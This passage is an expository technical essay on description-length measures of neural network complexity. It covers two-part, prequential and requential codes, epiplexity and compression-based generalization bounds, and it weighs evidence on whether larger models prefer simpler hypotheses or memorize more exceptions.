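1. She identifies the exceptions. There are about 2^80,800 ways to choose 10,000 pictures from a million, so this takes about 80,800 bits.
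2. She gives their labels. Nine possibilities remain for each, so this takes 10,000 × log2 9, or about 31,700 bits.

The corrections come to 112,500 bits. Alice could also have the model assign 99% probability to the rule's answer and divide the remaining 1% among the other nine classes. Each correct label then takes 0.0145 bits and each exception takes 9.8 bits, which gives the same total.

She can also put the list of exceptions in the model.

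| Description | Model | Data given the model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 0 | 3,322,000 | 3,322,000 |
| Rule, exceptions in the data part | 100,000 | 112,500 | 212,500 |
| Rule, exceptions in the model | 212,500 | 0 | 212,500 |

The last two descriptions are equally long, apart from a few bits that mark where the list begins. Storing the exceptions in the model more than doubles the model's length but leaves the total length nearly unchanged. Stored exceptions therefore make the model more complex, but they don't necessarily make the whole description more complex.

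### When storing an exception shortens the total

A list of exceptions doesn't help with new pictures. To shorten the total, the model has to store something that applies to several exceptions. Suppose 60 bits are enough to describe one unusual subpopulation, such as birds photographed from below, and give its label. Each member that the rule gets wrong takes 9.8 bits to list, so storing the description shortens the total if the dataset contains at least seven of them. With three members, leaving them in the data part uses fewer bits. In a dataset ten times as large, the same subpopulation would have about 30 members, and its description would be worth storing.

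By this count, storing a singleton in the model never saves enough to justify 60 bits. Storing it helps the learner predict later examples from the same subpopulation, which the description of the training set doesn't include. An accurate learner may therefore store singletons that the shortest two-part code would leave in the data part.

Storing random labels in the model saves no bits, even on later examples. If all million labels are random, they take 3.32 million bits whether they are in the model or in the data part.

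Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, measured both parts for tiny networks that predict strings from artificial languages. They started with networks that solved each task perfectly and made random changes over many generations. In some runs they kept the versions with the shortest total description, and in others those with the lowest training loss, with a limit on the network's length.

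| Language | Selected for | Model bits | Data bits | Total | Test loss above optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A run of a's, then equally many b's | Shortest total | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| A run of a's, then equally many b's | Lowest training loss | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |
| Simplified English | Shortest total | 414 | 2,232 | 2,646 | 2.0% |
| Simplified English | Lowest training loss | 2,625 | 2,142 | 4,767 | 39.4% |

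In the first language, fitting accidental details of the sample shortened the encoded data by 41 bits but lengthened the model by 291 bits. Those details did not recur in the test strings, so the longer network also did worse on them.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

The example assumed a length for the rule. For a neural network, we could calculate this length by multiplying the number of parameters by the bits in each. A network with a million 16-bit parameters would then take 16 million bits, nearly five times as many as the raw labels. By this measure, Alice should never use the network, however well it predicts.

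That product is only an upper limit on what a network contains. Qiu and colleagues consider a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. Its parameters would be hard to compress, but Alice could describe the network by sending the training program, the random starting point and those examples. A low parameter count doesn't guarantee simplicity either. Abudy and colleagues point out that a single parameter with enough digits could encode a whole collection of text.

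Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, instead consider how precisely Alice has to specify the parameters. In a textbook statistical model with d parameters and n examples, this takes about (d/2) × log2 n bits, or 10 bits per parameter for a million examples. In a neural network, many different parameter settings can give the same predictions, and Alice can send any of them. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists with a leading cost of only

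λ × log2 n

where λ, the learning coefficient, can be much smaller than d/2. If a model has two parameters and one has no effect, for instance, λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

They then took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of compressibility, but nobody knows its true value for large language models, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings used.

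### Paying for each example as it arrives

With a prequential code, Alice doesn't have to send a model at all. She and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. Alice encodes the first label using the network's prediction, and both of them train on it. Their networks stay identical, so she can use the updated predictions for the second label, and so on:

prequential length = sum over i of -log2 P(label i | network trained on examples 1 to i - 1)

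This total is the area under the loss curve. By the end, Bob has both the labels and the trained network.

Under the prequential code, an unexpected label might take 9.8 bits to send, but storing it afterward adds no more, because Bob already has it. If the stored label helps the network predict a later member of the same subpopulation, the total description length falls. A singleton is therefore worth storing if it is likely to improve later predictions more than it worsens them. Random labels take 3.32 bits each to send, and storing them saves nothing later.

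Researchers estimate the model's share of the total description length by subtracting the description length of the data under the final network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on the training data and calls the result the regret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on the same number of new examples.

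The two measures treat stored exceptions differently. In the example with a million pictures, suppose the loss averages 1 bit per label over the first 100,000 pictures and 0.1125 bits over the next 900,000. The prequential length is then 201,250 bits. Suppose also that the network may memorize the exceptions in later passes over the data without changing its predictions for new pictures.

| Final network | Regret | Excess description length |
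| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the rule | 88,750 bits | 88,750 bits |
| Knows the rule and has stored the exceptions | 201,250 bits | 88,750 bits |

In the second row, regret and excess description length differ by the 112,500 bits of exceptions. Regret includes them as part of the model, while excess description length counts only what improves predictions on new data. Donoway and colleagues explain why excess description length is near zero for random labels. It can be negative if memorizing makes predictions on new data worse. They also argue that what a model learns about rare inputs adds to it only in proportion to how often those inputs occur. Storing a subpopulation that makes up one example in 100,000 may save 9.8 bits each time it appears, but this averages only 0.0001 bits per example.

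Subtracting the training loss doesn't give a strict upper limit on the model's length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both terms may be longer than the shortest possible code, so their difference could be too small. Requential coding avoids this problem by giving a valid code for the model alone.

### Separating structure from random content

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all programs that run within a given time, they take the program P that minimizes

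length of P + expected bits to encode the data using P

Epiplexity is the first term for that program. The second term, time-bounded entropy, measures the content that remains unpredictable. Epiplexity is close to zero for random bits, because a short program that treats all strings as equally likely does as well as any other. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either.

The time limit matters because structured data can look random to a program that lacks the time to find the structure. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably distinguish from random bits. With unlimited time, a program could find the seed and use it to describe the whole string briefly. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers with limited time, such a string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

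In the example with a million pictures, a list of arbitrary exceptions would not count toward epiplexity. The definition averages over all the datasets the source might produce, and a list from one of them is useless for the others. But an unusual subpopulation with a consistent label recurs from one dataset to the next. If it takes 60 bits to describe and has at least seven expected members, the best program includes that description. Epiplexity can therefore include facts about rare groups, provided the dataset is large enough that those facts save more bits than they take to describe.

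Using neural networks, Finzi and colleagues estimated that more than 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, was random. Text had the most epiplexity of the three kinds of data they compared, though epiplexity was still a tiny fraction of the text's total information. The shares depend on the computing budget and the estimation method, and prequential estimates of epiplexity are typically several times higher than requential ones.

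### Predicting which features a network uses

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), the two-part code predicts when a network will switch from one feature to another. For N examples, the expected length is

model length + N × average bits per example

Only the second term grows with the dataset. A longer model that predicts better therefore gives the shorter total once

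N > extra model length / bits saved per example

To test this, the researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Besides the digit's shape, each picture had two clues. Its color was easy to learn but less reliable. A watermark at the edge, drawn from a bank of random patterns, was highly predictive, but a network could use it only by memorizing the patterns.

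Marty and colleagues estimated the description length for each clue with a prequential code, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks relied on the watermarks only when they had enough data, and they needed more data when the bank of patterns was larger. Memorizing arbitrary patterns can thus be part of the shortest description if the patterns occur often enough.

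With very little data, the shortest description may contain no rule. In the earlier example, storing the labels for 1,000 pictures takes only about 3,300 bits, far fewer than the 100,000-bit rule. Marty and colleagues call memorization the rational solution in such cases.

A prequential code gives a feature a short length if networks learn it from few examples, so one would expect networks to use that feature when data is scarce. This makes the high correlation less surprising. The theory predicts abrupt switches between features, but real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point.

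### Whether compression implies generalization

A short model comes with a guarantee about its error on new data. In the standard form that Qiu and colleagues give, for a model of L bits trained on n examples,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. With δ at 1%, the 100,000-bit rule has a guaranteed error of at most 19.6%. Adding the list of exceptions reduces training error from 1% to zero but raises the limit to 27.1%. The whole description is no longer than before, and the true error is still about 1%. The guarantee gets worse because it depends on the length of the model, not the total. It is also very loose in both cases.

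Yang and colleagues compared regret with the gap between training and test performance in 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100. The correlation between regret and this gap exceeded 0.9 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, an estimate of the information in the networks' parameters correlated with the gap at no more than 0.25.

Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. When a network fits its training labels, its training loss is close to zero, so regret is nearly the sum of its losses on pictures it had not yet trained on, and the gap between test and training loss is nearly its test loss. Regret is useful because it needs no test set, but the correlation is weak evidence that compression makes networks generalize.

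Yang and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. The condition fails when the parameters almost completely determine the training labels, so the proof doesn't cover networks that memorize strongly.

Their guarantee for deterministic training has a more basic problem, because it never rules out a test error of 100%. It applies to a fixed collection of examples, split at random into m for training and n for testing, and the description length in the proof includes the bits needed to specify the split. Suppose a labeling is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The chance that a random split puts exactly the wrongly labeled examples in the test set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The guarantee rules out only outcomes less likely than δ/2 times that chance,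 so it always allows this one.

### How much depends on the code

Description lengths also depend on the code that Alice and Bob agree on. If they already share a pretrained model that has memorized the exceptions, Alice doesn't have to send them. But no code can give every model a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k models can have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

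General-purpose programming languages limit the disagreement. The shortest programs for the same data in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator from one language to the other. The constant doesn't depend on the data, so it matters less as datasets grow. If a single exception takes 9.8 bits to store, however, the constant could easily be larger than that.

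Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that codes with a similar guarantee exist for transformers as resources grow without limit. They also tried training a transformer to minimize the length of such a code on the task of telling whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Training from a random start produced a model that took 2.8 million bits to describe, while one they built by hand took 870 bits. Both were right on all the training strings, but on strings unlike those in training, the trained model scored 60% and the hand-built one 100%. A long description may therefore mean that training failed to find a shorter one, even when the data has a simple rule.

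No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, because it would have to determine which programs eventually stop. Proving that data has no short description is also nearly always impossible. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string needs a program longer than that. So nobody could prove that the 10,000 exceptions in the example need 112,500 bits, because they might follow a rule that no one has found.

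## Whether bigger models prefer simpler hypotheses

Larger models store more exceptions from the same training data, and each stored exception adds to the length of a model's description. Some researchers nevertheless argue that larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, which is the tendency to learn functions that fit the data and have short descriptions. The two claims may be compatible, depending on what "simpler" means.

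### The claim and the evidence for it

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, state that deep networks are biased toward simple fits, "and the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". They offer this as one reason large networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. Many functions may fit the same data, but if large networks are all biased toward the simplest ones, they will tend to develop similar representations.

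Huh and colleagues' experiments measure how similar models' representations are, and don't test whether larger models prefer simpler solutions. They rely on earlier papers for that claim. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also agreed more closely with vision models about which items resemble each other, though the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huh and colleagues suggest that the similarity could also arise because larger networks can come closer to the best solution and because training on more tasks rules out more solutions.

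Wilson (2025) writes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that, after training, a model with more parameters can fit into less memory than a model with fewer. He calls the reason for this an open question.

Part of his evidence comes from Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, who studied effective dimensionality. This is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data pins down:

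effective dimensionality = sum over i of λ_i / (λ_i + α)

Each λ_i measures how sharply the loss curves upward when the parameters move in one direction, and α is a constant. With α = 1, a direction with λ = 99 counts as 0.99 and one with λ = 0.01 counts as about 0.01. A network with few sharp directions should be easier to compress, because its parameters need little precision along most directions.

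In Wilson's image classifier example, effective dimensionality rises with width until the network can fit its training data, then falls. Wilson acknowledges that many language models are not overparameterized, so this evidence may not apply to them.

He also cites *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which measured the complexity of a number sequence by the size of the smallest formula that generates it. GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained language models with random parameters preferred simple sequences. But this finding is about what the models generate, and a model that prefers simple sequences can still have a very long description itself.

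Wilson tentatively suggests that adding parameters enlarges the regions of parameter space with simple solutions faster than those with overfitted ones, so training is more likely to land on a simple solution. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested a related idea on small image networks whose parameters can only be +1 or -1. They estimated the most common test accuracy among all parameter settings that label every training image correctly. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent on handwritten digits.

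| Training images | Typical setting, 76,000 parameters | Typical setting, 152,000 parameters | Gradient descent, 152,000 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 89.0% |

Doubling the number of parameters raised typical accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On pictures of clothing, the change ranged from -0.1 to +1.7 points. This gives Wilson's explanation some support. However, gradient descent found much better solutions than the typical one, though its advantage generally shrank with more data. The experiment also measured accuracy, not description length, so better solutions in larger networks were not necessarily simpler.

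### Three readings of "simpler"

Suppose a small model finishes training with a loss of 3.5 and a description of 50 million bits. A larger model trained on the same data reaches 3.5 partway through, when its description is 30 million bits long. It finishes with a loss of 3.0 and a description of 80 million bits.

The larger model is simpler at equal loss but more complex at the end of training. Neither comparison shows whether it reduced its loss from 3.5 to 3.0 by learning general rules or by storing separate cases. The claim that bigger models prefer simpler hypotheses can therefore mean that their hypotheses are shorter at equal loss, that their hypotheses are shorter when training ends, or that the models favor a general rule over a list of cases.

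### How requential coding works

Testing the first two readings requires a code whose length reflects what a model has learned. Parameter counts don't measure this, and a prequential code also includes every unpredictable detail of the training data. Qiu and colleagues designed requential coding to avoid both problems.

It uses two models, a teacher trained on real data and a student trained on text that the student itself generates. The teacher selects which of these samples the student learns from. Alice has both models, while Bob starts with only an identical copy of the untrained student. Each round has three steps.

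1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches. Alice and Bob use the same random seed, so both copies produce the same series.
2. Alice chooses a candidate by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities. She sends Bob only its number.
3. Both train their copies of the student on that batch.

By the end, Bob has the trained student without ever having received the teacher or the real data.

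If the teacher considers a batch 1,000 times as likely as the student does, a suitable candidate turns up after about 1,000 tries, and a number of that size takes about ten bits. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the cost of a round is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

KL(teacher, student) = sum over batches of Q × log2(Q / P)

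Here Q is the teacher's probability for a batch and P is the student's. Suppose the student gives two possible words 50% each, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.28 bits, whereas sending a particular word using the student's predictions would take a full bit. If the teacher were also split evenly, the divergence would be zero though the word would be unpredictable, so random content adds almost nothing to the code's length.

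The total code length is about the sum of these divergences over training, plus an overhead for each batch that is negligible at the batch sizes used. On real data, the sum is roughly the area between the student's and teacher's loss curves, while the length of a prequential code is the whole area under a loss curve. In models with 100 million parameters, the requential code was one to two orders of magnitude shorter per token than the prequential code.

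Sending a model this way would be impractical, because the number of candidates Alice has to search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This gives the length of the code and takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Shorter at equal loss

They trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on character-level web text and on small images, and models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on another web dataset. For each dataset, they measured how many bits each larger model needed to reach the final loss of the smallest model in the comparison.

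Larger models needed fewer bits of code to reach the same loss. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models trained on the same stream of samples had a similar effect. The group matched a single model's loss with a shorter code, even though it had more parameters in total.

Larger models may prefer simpler hypotheses even though they memorize more. Most evidence that they memorize more comes from comparing models after training on the same data, when the larger models also have lower loss. At equal loss, the larger model is at an earlier stage of training and has had less opportunity to store exceptions. Comparing models at equal loss has limited practical relevance, however, because developers don't normally stop training a large model as soon as it matches a small one.

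Computation may explain part of the difference. Encoding and decoding with a larger student take more computation, and Qiu and colleagues think a smaller model might compress further with more computation, for example if a larger model encoded its training data. The measured lengths are upper limits, so although larger models have short descriptions at a given loss, smaller models may have equally short ones.

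The code also describes the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way. The teacher might come to assign a higher probability to a rare passage in the real data without ever generating it, so the student would never train on it. The student may therefore lack some of the exceptions that an ordinary model of the same size would store. The best defense of the simplicity claim is that the student's loss stays close to the teacher's, so whatever the student lacks contributes little to average prediction.

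### Shorter at the end of training

The second reading is closer to Wilson's wording, but the results for language models don't support it. In a compute-optimal comparison, Qiu and colleagues found that bits per parameter fell as models grew, once they excluded the smallest ones. The total code length in bits still rose, but more slowly than the parameter count. For instance, if code length grew as the 0.8 power of parameter count, a model with ten times the parameters would have a code 6.3 times as long.

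Slower growth still matters for generalization. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a guarantee for language models that depends on C, roughly the length of the model in nats per training token. In the simplified form that applies to a model with a valid code,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C × ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved at the compute-optimal point in training.

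In that test, they rounded every parameter to a fixed number of bits, so C was the same at every size. The guarantee improved with size because the loss varied less in larger models and rounding harmed their predictions less. But it was still loose: in a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, it allowed the expected loss to exceed the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token, when the training loss was about 2. They also estimated that the information in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count, but their method did not give a valid code for the model.

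Requential coding supplies a code that gives a tighter guarantee. For the model with 247 million parameters trained on web text, the guarantee allowed a gap of 0.26 nats per character. Inverting the formula gives a code length of at most about 120 million bits, or half a bit per parameter. If bits per parameter keep falling as models grow, the guaranteed gap will approach zero even though the code keeps getting longer.

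The guarantee concerns what would happen if each token in the training text were drawn again after the same preceding text, so it doesn't directly cover new documents. It is also an average over tokens, so a model could fail badly on rare material with little effect on the average.

In a fixed-data comparison on 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 nats for the smallest model to 1.38 for the largest. The larger model's code need not have been shorter, because a lower training loss can outweigh a larger penalty for code length. By the formula, with Σ around 0.1, doubling a code from 20 million to 40 million bits would raise the penalty from about 0.16 to 0.24 nats, so the guarantee would still improve if the training loss fell by more than 0.08 nats. Qiu and colleagues conclude only that larger models reach lower training loss without retaining disproportionately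 more information, so larger models may still retain more in total.

Requential coding does reflect memorization. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the penalty for its code length soon rose faster than the loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data. This experiment tested the effect of repetition, not of model size.

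Another problem is that the code includes everything the student learns, even what it later forgets, so its length can only grow during training. This probably affects comparisons between sizes, because smaller models seem to forget more, and more of their measured length may therefore come from information they no longer hold. Correcting for this would shorten the codes of small models more than those of large ones, which would make the second reading harder to defend.

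Growing memorization limits the idea that bigger models prefer simpler hypotheses. On the same data, larger language models show more unintended memorization, so their total description can shrink only if the part that covers general patterns shrinks by more than the stored details add. However, measured codes are only upper limits, so a longer code doesn't prove that the shortest description is longer. The idea has more support among image classifiers that can already fit all their labels. Their effective dimensionality falls with size, and Lukasik and colleagues found that average leave-one-out memorization scores on CIFAR-100 fell slightly too. Critics can object that language models trained on trillions of tokens are far from fitting all their data.

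### A general rule or separate cases

The third reading concerns what a model learns when both a rule and a list of cases would fit. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts in *Latent Taxonomies*. They asked whether language models generalize as people do. Someone who learns that robins have a certain kind of bone will think sparrows are more likely than whales to have it, because robins and sparrows are both birds.

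Eight invented entities belonged to a tree with three levels of categories. Each entity had six shared properties, two from each level. Two entities in the same lowest category shared all six, while pairs farther apart in the tree shared four or two. The training sentences never mentioned the categories, so a model could discover them only from the shared properties.

One entity also had a "probe" property that never appeared with its closest relative, the target. Each of the six entities outside that pair had its own control property. The measure of generalization was

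induction advantage = log P(probe property | target) - average log P(control property | target)

A positive value means the model extends a new property to a close relative more readily than to a distant one. The researchers added these facts to every batch for 5,000 training steps, alongside the ordinary training text. They repeated each experiment with three sets of invented words.

Models did learn to generalize along the tree. Removing the shared properties eliminated the advantage, so it depended on the categories. But the advantage generally fell as models grew, both across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and between OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. Larger Pythia models also memorized the stated facts faster, but their advantage during the first 1,000 steps was smaller.

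Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the facts so quickly that they have less need to learn the categories. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test it by slowing down memorization in a large model to see whether generalization improved. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only difference.

The tree allowed little compression. By a rough count, recording which of the eight entities has each of the 14 shared properties takes 112 bits, while describing the tree and assigning each property to one of its seven branching points takes about 48. That saves about 64 bits, but even the smallest model had room for millions. A larger set of entities would favor learning the categories more strongly, though Sobotka and colleagues expect the effect they measured to be weaker for real categories, which overlap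 and have exceptions.

Defenders of the simplicity claim have a good reply to this experiment. Extending the probe property to the target saves no bits on the training data, because the training text never links the two. After thousands of batches in which the target never has that property, a good learner might conclude that it doesn't, so the larger models' failure to extend it would not be an error.

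The critics' best answer is that the measure compares the two properties. A model that has learned the categories should assign a higher probability to the target having the close relative's property than the distant entity's, even if it rates both as unlikely. Larger models distinguished less sharply between the two.

Growing memorization therefore limits the third reading, at least when a model sees a small set of facts very often, but doesn't refute it in general. The larger OLMo models that Huang and colleagues trained learned a rare rule that smaller ones missed, whereas Song and Ye's larger models memorized answers before they learned the rule behind them. A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to learn the wrong rule, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' larger classifiers.

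Sobotka and colleagues also found that models usually generalized more along the tree if they had trained for longer on ordinary text before training on the same facts. They saw this in Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. Developers often train larger models on more data, which could offset some of the decline with size, but the experiments did not vary model size and the amount of data together. Larger models may also need more exposure to the facts before they learn the categories, and the researchers did not test how much each size would need.
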